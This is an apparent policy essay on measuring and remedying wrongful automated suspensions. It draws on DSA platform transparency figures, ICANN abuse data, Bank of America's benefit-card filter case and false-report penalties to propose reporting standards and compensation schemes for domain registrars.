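The DSA requires companies to publish indicators of accuracy for their automated tools, but Jia (2023) pointed out that it doesn't specify which data to measure against or what counts as the correct answer. Literal accuracy, correct predictions divided by all predictions, is nearly useless when violations are rare. Software that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate at the invented registrar. Jia argued for reporting precision and recall instead. Recall is the share of violating items that the system catches.

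The first reports in the Commission's common format cover the second half of 2025 and contain all three measures. Trujillo and colleagues collected them from eight platforms. If a platform calculated all three measures from the same sample, anyone can work out what share of that sample broke the rules.

TikTok reported 91.8% accuracy, 97.6% precision and 93.8% recall. At those rates, out of 1,000 violating items, the system would catch 938 and miss 62. Since 97.6% of its removals are correct, it would also remove about 23 innocent items, for a total of 85 errors. An accuracy of 91.8% means those errors are 8.2% of the sample, so the sample would have about 1,037 items, of which only 37 are innocent.

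| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Share of the sample that must have broken the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube (user content) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | About 1% or less |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No share fits |

TikTok seems to have tested its software on content that was almost all in violation, while Facebook and YouTube seem to have used something closer to everything people post. Their accuracy figures are therefore not comparable. A regulator who ranked the platforms by accuracy would put Facebook first, although its software missed nearly half of the violations. YouTube's recall would mean that its software catches about one violation in 670, which is so low that YouTube probably counted something unusual. YouTube's row is also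 approximate because the company supplied ranges for its automated tools.

Snapchat's reported accuracy is too low to be consistent with its reported precision and recall. With 94% precision and 95% recall, accuracy can't be lower than about 89%, even if the sample contained no innocent items that the software correctly left alone. Snap must have used different samples or definitions for these figures. According to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report* (2026), Snap has since replaced its report for that period with a second version, so the figures may have changed.

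Even the number of decisions is in doubt. Each platform reports its actions in its own transparency report and again, one by one, in the European Commission's database. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms. TikTok reported 259 million such actions but entered 169 million in the database. YouTube reported 30 million for user content and entered 0.17 million, while X reported 21 million and entered none. For the same number of mistakes, YouTube's error rate would be more than 170 times higher using the database total than using the reported one. The common format makes such comparisons possible, as the Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) anticipated.

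### TikTok's 2.5 million wrong removals

TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to the trade publication Social Media Today. The publication reports that automated systems handled 93.8% of the violating content without human review, the same number that TikTok filed as recall. TikTok said that 97.6% of automated decisions had been "confirmed as correct". These figures imply about 105 million automated removals, of which 2.4%, or about 2.5 million, were wrong, an average of nearly 14,000 a day.

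The figure of 2.5 million mistaken removals may be about right if auditors confirmed the decisions by judging a random sample. If "confirmed" means only that nobody overturned the decision, the figure is a minimum, because mistaken removals that nobody challenged count as correct.

TikTok has used the weaker meaning before. Its *DSA Transparency Report October to December 2023* defines accuracy as the share of videos and ads for which the original decision stood, and gives a figure of 98.6%. That quarter, TikTok received 1.59 million appeals from people whose content or livestreaming it had restricted, and it restored 945,095 items. That equals about 7% of the 13.4 million removals and feature restrictions it reported, compared with an official error rate of 1.4%. TikTok warns that the counts are not directly comparable, because some appeals concern decisions from the previous quarter. A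 more likely reason for most of the gap is that TikTok had just added milder restrictions on videos to the calculation, and it imposed 60.7 million of them. Few people contest such small restrictions, so including them lowers the error rate even if the number of wrong removals stays the same.

The worldwide totals raise a similar doubt about 2025. TikTok removed 204.5 million videos in the third quarter and later reinstated 8.95 million, according to Lanka Business Online's *TikTok releases Q3 2025 community guidelines enforcement report*. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million removals and 8.36 million reinstatements for the fourth quarter. Reinstatements were 4.6% of removals over the half-year. That share should be lower than the true error rate, because it includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed, yet it is nearly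 twice the 2.4% error rate that TikTok reported for automated decisions in the EU. If the worldwide share applied in the EU, TikTok would have wrongly removed over 5 million items there. The worldwide figures include removals by staff and count only videos, which may explain part of the difference.

TikTok's reports are also hard to compare over time. For the first half of 2025, TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 27.8 million removals and 99.2% accuracy, which would mean at most about 220,000 wrong removals. The same calculation for the second half of the year gives eleven times as many. The Commission's new template took effect between the two reports, and a fourfold rise in removals suggests that TikTok also began counting more kinds of content. The two accuracy rates therefore don't show whether TikTok's moderation became better or worse.

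### Errors by language

The DSA requires very large platforms to break down their accuracy by each official EU language. Of the eight platforms, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24. X covered seven, Pinterest gave no breakdown, and Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat explained it generally doesn't track the language of content.

Error rates by country are a poor substitute for error rates by language. They can't show whether software makes more mistakes with Turkish or Arabic posts in Germany than with German ones, and a country with several languages gets a single average. They can also mislead when errors are counted from overturned decisions. TikTok's 2023 report gives an error rate of 2.8% for Greece and 0.4% for Slovakia. The software may handle Greek badly, or Greek users may appeal more often, and only an audit of both countries could show which.

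### What the domain name industry publishes

Registrars and registries publish far less than platforms about their mistakes, and the main official figures are about failures to act on abuse. ICANN reports monthly on how it enforces the DNS abuse rules. Between October 2024 and September 2025, it closed 212 phishing cases with registrars. The registrar had suspended the domain name in 141 of them. In another 44, about a fifth, the registrar had no actionable evidence of abuse, even though the complaint had passed ICANN's initial screening.

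ICANN also sorted 156 abuse cases by the kind of domain involved, and ten of them were compromised domains. The figures don't show whether those ten holders lost a whole website or only one page because of someone else's crime. ICANN's categories for closing a registrar's case describe suspension as an appropriate way to stop abuse. None of them covers suspending the wrong customer, so a registrar could suspend innocent people all year without it showing in these tables.

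NiceNIC's monthly count of paused and restored names is more informative, but it leaves out customers whose names were wrongly paused and who never asked for them back. Among hosts, Automattic, which owns WordPress.com and Tumblr, publishes the number of notices about illegal content, how many led to action and the median handling time. People who report pages can use these figures to judge the service, but page owners can't use them to work out how often the company makes mistakes.

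ICANN could cheaply improve the measurement of wrongful suspensions by asking registrars how many names they suspended for DNS abuse, how many they restored because the suspension was wrong, and how long those names were offline. Registrars already keep these records to bill customers and answer complaints. Publishing reversals alone could reward registrars that never admit a mistake. An audit figure would address this by including mistakes that auditors find and registrars haven't admitted.

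The EU's rules may make some of this information public. Registrars that have EU customers and are not micro or small enterprises must also use the common template, and their first full-year report covers 2026. They must publish it within two months of the end of the year, according to the text of the rules on the legal database Lexaris. In the template, registrars must describe accuracy and error indicators in free text, so they can comply with one vague sentence or explain a proper audit.

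### A minimum set of public figures

A useful report would fit on one page. The table fills it in for one month at the invented registrar.

| Figure to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Suspensions, by who decided | 15,000 holds, of which software alone placed 13,920 |
| Appeals received and won | 1,020 received, 300 won |
| Error rate from a blind random audit | 16 of 400, or 4% (range 2% to 6%) |
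| Wrong suspensions that only the audit found | 8 |
| Error rate by language or customer group | 3% for most sites, 23% for sites in less common languages |
| Time offline for wronged customers | 4 hours for those who appealed, 86 hours on average for all |
| Missed abuse | About 5% of abusive names, from samples of unflagged names |
| Method | Who judged the cases, what they saw, and what changed since the last report |

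Time to restoration is the easiest of these figures to get wrong. The registrar wrongly suspends 20 customers each day. The ten who appeal are back online after 4 hours, and the ten who don't stay offline until their holds expire after seven days, or 168 hours. The average for all 20 is 86 hours, but a registrar that measures only successful appeals will report 4 hours. Registrars should measure from when the service stops, because a customer may need a day to notice the outage and another to find the appeal form.

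The registrar should also publish how long the slowest tenth of cases take. An average can improve while a few customers wait for weeks, and those customers suffer most of the harm.

The monthly audit makes little sense for small operators. A registrar that suspends 20 names a month can instead have all 240 of a year's cases judged again and publish the result annually. It should combine small groups of customers in the published figures, since a figure for three Estonian bakeries could identify them.

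A published error rate deserves little trust if the company chose which cases to audit. An outside lawyer or accountant can draw the sample from the full list of suspensions, which takes an hour or two, and check that the company handed over every file. Missing files should count as errors, so that the company can't lower its error rate by losing files that show mistakes. The European Commission notes that the DSA already requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year, and those auditors could also draw and check the sample.

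Companies will sometimes have to correct their figures, as Snap may have done. The EU template rules require a provider to mark the new version, explain the reason and the changes, and keep every version public for at least five years. A registrar outside the EU could do the same. Customers could then see whether its error rate fell because it made fewer mistakes or because it had changed the definition.

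## Paying for wrongful suspensions and deterring false reports

A registrar that honestly publishes its error rate will work hard to lower it only if it loses something when it makes mistakes. In July 2026, after Farzaneh Badii told members of ICANN's working group on associated domain checks about the 73 disabled domains, they argued over whether registrars do lose anything.

### What a wrongful suspension costs the registrar

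Badii argued that registrars risk ICANN enforcement and damage to their reputation if they do too little about abuse, but face "essentially no cost for over-suspending". That makes suspending names in bulk on thin evidence the cheapest way to comply. Trachtenberg replied that the registrar loses the renewal fees and the customer, and that no registrar wants to be known for arbitrary suspensions. Eberhard Lisse, who sat in the group for the country-code registries, objected that some registrars have no reputation to protect. Trachtenberg answered that those companies care most about revenue and would suspend too little.

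That answer covers the worst and best registrars but leaves out those in between, which want to keep their ICANN contracts while competing on price and can't afford much checking. Suppose the invented registrar keeps $2 a year from each name after costs, and a typical customer stays five years. A wrongful suspension that drives the customer away costs the registrar $10, while a four-hour outage costs the customer's small site $400. Trachtenberg is right that the registrar loses something, but its loss is a fortieth of the customer's, which is much too little to make a registrar careful.

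The incentive is stronger for large customers. On the same assumptions, the holder of 73 names is worth $730 to the registrar, and checking each name for six minutes would take 7.3 hours and cost about $220 at $30 an hour. Trachtenberg's incentive should therefore have worked in Badii's example, but by her account it didn't, perhaps because a registrar expects no renewals from a customer it believes is a criminal.

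The risk of being penalized for doing too little may also be smaller than Badii assumes. Lisse estimated, without giving a source, that ICANN sends 2,500 to 4,000 informal compliance notifications a year and that 15 to 20 of them become formal breach notices. With about 2,800 accredited registrars, a registrar's average chance of receiving a formal notice would be under 1% a year, although such a notice can end its business.

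Evidence could settle much of this. If Badii is right, blind audits should find a higher share of wrongful suspensions after the stricter contract of April 2024 than before, and a further rise at registrars that ICANN's compliance staff have just contacted. If Trachtenberg is right, wrongly suspended customers should move their domains to other registrars, and registrars that lose many of them should become more careful. ICANN does not collect the figures for either test. Under GNSO's draft, ICANN would review the policy after two years, but it would measure consistent checks, enforceable duties and the disruption of abuse campaigns, none of which concerns innocent holders.

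### The benefit cards that Bank of America froze

In 2020 Bank of America paid unemployment benefits for 12 US states on prepaid debit cards. The pandemic brought millions of new claimants and a great deal of fraud. Thieves stole from genuine cardholders, and criminals who had obtained benefits dishonestly filed false theft claims to get more money, according to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in *Federal Regulators Fine Bank of America $225 Million Over Botched Disbursement*.

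Until September 2020, the bank's investigation of a transaction reported as unauthorized could include comparing its location with the cardholder's home and habits, watching cash-machine footage or contacting the cardholder. From 28 September, according to the CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022), the bank ran every such dispute through an automated filter with three indicators. If a dispute matched any of them, the bank concluded without further investigation that nothing was wrong, refused the refund and froze the account. A victim who reported a theft could therefore lose access to the benefits left in the account, which could not receive new payments while frozen.

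In an internal presentation that month, the bank acknowledged that establishing fraud required a detailed review of each account, which "given the volume, is unmanageable". It nevertheless applied the filter to past cases too. In California, it ran the filter on more than 11,000 disputes that it had already investigated and paid, and took the money back.

The freezes lacked nearly every safeguard that a suspension needs. The Californian refusal letters didn't mention the freeze, and some customers were never notified of it. To regain access, customers generally had to prove their identity to the state's employment department, which answered and resolved 1% of its calls in August 2020. The bank had not told the department about the filter beforehand. Until March 2021, customers could avoid the identity requirement only if a hardship complaint reached the bank's executives through a legislator,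 a lawyer, a legal aid group or the press. Customers went without benefits for weeks and sometimes months, and some faced eviction, foreclosure or the loss of a car.

In July 2022 the CFPB fined the bank $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings. By the CFPB's count, the filter alone had wrongly rejected about 188,000 disputes, so the two fines come to roughly $1,200 per dispute.

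The fines did not go directly to those customers. The OCC's share went to the Treasury and the CFPB's to a relief fund for victims. Customers were to receive separate redress, which the CFPB estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. The order divided it into three parts:

1. repayment of the disputed transactions that the filter had wrongly refused;
2. a lump sum for the harm caused by the time without access, under a method that the CFPB had to review;
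3. an individual review by an independent administrator for customers who could document larger losses.

Few people can document what a month without money cost them, so the lump sum matters most to the poorest customers. The individual review means that someone who lost a home can receive more than that sum. The bank also had to look for customers' current addresses and could not make them give up any legal right in return for payment. The order forbade the bank to reject disputes or freeze benefit cards solely because of an automated filter, but it leaves open how thorough the additional human review must be.

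### What a domain holder lacks

The cardholders could rely on the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a US law that sets out what a bank must do when a customer disputes a payment. Holders of generic domain names have no equivalent to most of its protections.

| Protection | US benefit-card customer | Holder of a generic domain name |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | The bank must investigate in good faith and have a reasonable basis for refusing | The registrar need not investigate the holder's reply |
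| Deadline | 10 business days, or longer if the bank credits the money in the meantime | None |
| Regulator | Can fine the bank and order redress | ICANN enforces the duty to stop abuse, with no matching duty to undo mistakes |
| Private claim | Under the statute | Mostly under the registrar's own contract |

The most useful part of the deadline rule is that a bank needing more than ten business days must provisionally credit the disputed sum to the customer. It then has 45 days, or 90 in some cases, to finish investigating. The bank therefore bears the cost of a slow investigation. A registrar can take on the burden of delay in the same way by restoring a name while an appeal is open.

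Private suits add some pressure. *Who qualifies for the $2 million Bank of America settlement* (Gendron, 2026) describes a class settlement for customers whose reports of unauthorized card or cash-machine transactions the bank had denied. US law gives domain holders a comparable right in one situation, when they lose a name under a trademark dispute policy and can ask a federal court to review the matter. A holder accused of phishing has no such right, and Lisse pointed out that any recourse gets harder when the registrar and the customer are in different countries. According to GNSO's transcript, the text that the working group discussed in May acknowledged that existing mechanisms may not offer holders sufficiently transparent remedies.

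European holders are a little better off because the DSA lets customers claim compensation for losses that an operator causes by breaching the act. But a registrar that counts as a mere conduit has few duties under the act, so its customer would have to show that the hold was careless or disproportionate under Article 14.

### What full repair takes

Restoring the service repairs only part of the damage. Blocklists, hosts and payment firms may have copied the accusation, and those that did will keep acting on it. A bakery whose name has spread to five blocklists has to find each one, learn its procedure and wait. CircleID's *What the Interisle Report Reveals* argues that a blocklist can act on moderate suspicion because its mistakes are small and quickly corrected, which is true of a single list but not of several together.

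The registrar is better placed to do this work if its software records every company to which it sends an accusation. After a reversal, it can send each recipient a withdrawal with the original case number, ask for confirmation, and check the main blocklists again after a day and a week. It should also give the shop a short statement that a bank or host can verify on the registrar's website, because a payment firm that dropped the shop over the phishing report will want more than the shop's word.

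The registrar should also correct its own records. Under the GNSO's draft, a false finding left on file could trigger an associated domain check a year later, in which the registrar would investigate the customer's other domains. The registrar should mark the finding as its own mistake so that its software ignores it but auditors can still count it.

An operator should do all this without waiting for a request. The CFPB found that, until at least December 2021, Bank of America corrected the 11,000 reversed refunds only when a cardholder asked it to reconsider. A registrar should also, at a minimum, refund the registration fee for the time the name was disabled. Lisse called it fraudulent for a registrar to disable names and return none of the money. For a business, though, that refund would be a few cents, far less than its lost sales.

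### Full damages and the speed of suspensions

Registrars have a strong objection to paying for those lost sales. A registrar that must pay for every mistake, but gains nothing when it stops a theft, will hesitate to act against real phishing. The break-even formula shows by how much. Let K be what ignoring a phishing page costs the registrar itself, through ICANN's enforcement and damage to its name, and let s be the share of the wronged customer's loss, W, that it must repay. A registrar that considers only its own costs will suspend when

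p × K > (1 − p) × sW, which rearranges to p > sW / (K + sW).

Suppose K, the registrar's share of the victims' loss, is $20, or 1% of the $2,000 of harm that a prompt suspension prevents. If a small site loses $400 in a four-hour outage, a registrar that repays the whole loss will want to be 95% sure before it suspends the site, although the break-even probability is 17%. A registrar that repays nothing will act on any suspicion. The registrar's threshold equals the break-even probability when it repays 1% of the customer's loss, the same share it bears of the victims' loss.

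Full damages for wrongful suspensions would therefore make sense only if registrars also paid the victims of phishing pages they ignored. Otherwise, full damages would protect customers by leaving phishing victims exposed. But 1% of $400 is $4, which is too little to repair any harm.

A fixed hourly payment avoids most of this conflict if it penalises slow correction rather than the original decision. Suppose the registrar promises to pay $5 for every hour that a wrongly suspended name stays offline, starting four hours after the holder answers the accusation. In an ordinary week, its reviewers answer appeals within four hours, so it pays nothing and has no new reason to hesitate over a phishing report. Now suppose the faulty rule described earlier suspends 5,000 innocent names and 2,500 owners appeal. If the registrar leaves those 2,500 names offline until their holds expire after seven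 days, it owes up to $820 for each, or about $2 million in total. If it releases them all within four hours, it owes nothing.

The customer doesn't have to prove a loss, so the two sides don't have to argue over a few hundred dollars. The delayed start also makes fraud difficult. Without it, a cheat could buy names at $4.71, fill them with harmless pages that look like phishing, and collect payments for a week. Because the clock starts only with an answer, a reviewer would look at the page before the cheat had earned anything.

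The payment still has weaknesses. It gives the registrar a reason to reject good appeals, so it should also be due when an outside reviewer finds that the registrar rejected one wrongly. Customers who never appeal would receive nothing, so the registrar should pay them a flat sum when an audit finds the mistake. The main weakness is that $5 an hour means little to a shop that loses $5,000 an hour. The Bank of America order suggests a solution, which is to pay everyone a fixed sum and let those who lost far more file individual claims with evidence. The registrar could cap the individual claims and insure against them.

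### Why false reporters seldom pay

When a registrar acts on a convincing lie, the person who told it is also at fault, sometimes more so than the registrar. The best-known American penalty for false reports is section 512(f) of the Copyright Act. Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a copyright takedown notice, or in a counter-notice disputing one, is liable for the resulting damages and legal costs. Congress passed it in 1998, and a court first awarded money for a false takedown notice in 2014, according to *Judge Awards WordPress Owner Damages in False DMCA Takedown Case* (Esquenet and Bulger, 2015).

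The main obstacle is the word "knowingly". Most courts ask whether the sender actually believed the claim, even if the belief was unreasonable. Eric Goldman's blog post *A 512(f) Case Survived a Motion to Dismiss. Guess What Happened Next* describes a case from Waltham, Massachusetts, that shows how little this test can require. Channel 781, a local news outlet on YouTube, had posted clips of city government meetings, taken from recordings by the contractor that films them for public television. In September 2023 the contractor sent YouTube three notices about 15 videos. YouTube removed them and temporarily deactivated the channel's account.

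The channel sued, arguing that its clips were fair use, which US law permits without the owner's consent. Before sending the notices, an employee of the contractor had read an e-mail about fair use, watched a YouTube video on the subject and decided that unedited clips did not qualify. On 18 August 2026 the court ruled for the contractor. It said the employee's analysis "may have been deficient", but he had considered the question, and any wish to censor the channel was irrelevant. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, announced an appeal and warned in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case* (2026) that considering fair use could become a formality.

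A reasonable argument for the lenient standard is that fair use is hard even for judges, and an honest photographer might never complain if a wrong guess meant paying the other side's lawyers. But the standard also protects senders who deliberately avoid finding out whether their claims are valid. *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* (2026), on the same blog, reports that courts have become more willing to treat "willful blindness" as knowledge. That seems a better balance, because it holds senders liable for deliberately not checking but not for honest mistakes.

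Claimants who win mostly face unusual opponents. The games company Bungie beat a man who admitted that he had sent notices without any authority and had "gravely messed up", according to *Plaintiffs Make Some Progress in 512(f) Cases*. Other claimants won because the defendant never appeared in court, but a defendant's absence doesn't guarantee a win. In October 2025, a copyright owner who had accused an Amazon seller of lying in a dispute lost against an absent defendant because the owner had not alleged that Amazon relied on the lie (*Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options*, on Eric Goldman's blog). In September 2026, a Texas court ruled that section 512(f) provides damages but no injunction, so a target can't use it to get an urgent order against further notices.

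Other rules penalise false claims in their own fields.

| Rule | Who can be penalised | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Section 512(f) | Sender of a knowingly false copyright notice or counter-notice | Damages and legal costs |
| US trademark law | Someone who knowingly misrepresents that a domain name copies a trademark | Damages |
| Ordinary domain dispute | Trademark owner who brings a complaint in bad faith | A public finding |
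| Uniform Rapid Suspension | Trademark owner with two abusive complaints, or one deliberate falsehood | A one-year ban from the procedure |
| DSA Article 23 | Person who often sends a larger platform manifestly unfounded notices | After a warning, the platform stops processing the notices for a time |
| DSA rules on trusted flaggers | Flagger that sends many inaccurate or poorly supported notices | The regulator can suspend or revoke the status |

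No row in the table covers a false phishing report to a registrar. If BrandShield had sent itch.io's registrar a knowingly false copyright notice, section 512(f) would have applied. Calling the problem phishing, as Corcoran described, avoids the risk of liability under that section and gets a faster response. Someone harmed by a false phishing report would have to rely on general claims such as defamation or interference with business.

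Public findings don't seem to stop determined complainants. *RDNH Findings*, a running list of domain disputes in which panels found that the trademark owner had abused the process, has at least eight entries between 13 July and 13 August 2026, and lawyers represented the complainant in at least four of them. Article 23 is better suited to people who send a platform many unfounded notices than to someone who sends one devastating lie, because it applies to those who do so "frequently". Platforms must consider the number and share of unfounded notices, their gravity and, where they can tell, the sender's intention.

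Registrars can fill some of the gap by contract. In return for access to the fast queue, a company could agree to pay a fee for each wrong report and to lose access after a set number of them. At $50 per wrong report, a brand-protection firm that sends 1,000 reports a month would pay $500 if 1% were wrong and $15,000 if 30% were. These terms should not apply to members of the public. Someone who reports a genuine bank page by mistake does no harm if the reviewer opens the page, and the threat of a fee would mostly silence people who report real fraud. If a reporter knowingly lies, the registrar can keep the evidence and give it to the wronged customer, subject to privacy law, so that the customer knows whom to sue.

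### Protecting operators that follow a set procedure

Lawmakers could also protect registrars that follow a fair procedure from lawsuits over honest mistakes. American copyright law already does this for hosts. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a host that removes material after a notice is protected from its customer's claims if it tells the customer, passes any counter-notice to the complainant and restores the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues. Treating the accused customer properly is therefore in the host's own interest. Section 230, which protects good-faith removal of other material, has no such conditions.

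Two weeks is much too slow for a whole domain name, but the same structure would work with shorter deadlines. The conditions should be facts that a stranger can check in the case file. The registrar would have to show that it opened the reported page before the hold, sent reasons when the hold began, had a person answer the appeal by the promised hour, and sent corrections within a day of a reversal. A looser condition, such as considering the evidence in good faith, would invite the kind of minimal effort that succeeded in Waltham. The protection should cover large damages claims but never the fixed hourly payment, which gives the registrar a reason to correct mistakes quickly.

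Such protection does little for a registrar whose terms already exclude nearly all liability. Lawmakers would have to limit those exclusions before registrars had anything to gain from the procedure. ICANN can't limit them because its contracts don't bind the courts.

ICANN could, however, protect registrars from its own enforcement. Ching Chiao, who represents the Business Constituency in the working group, pointed out that a registrar accused of skipping an associated domain check cannot repair the breach months later, because the information will have changed by then. A registrar that fears a breach notice therefore has a reason to suspend every linked name. If ICANN accepted a complete record of a reasonable check as a full defence, even when a name left online later turned out to be abusive, registrars could leave doubtful names online with less fear of a notice.
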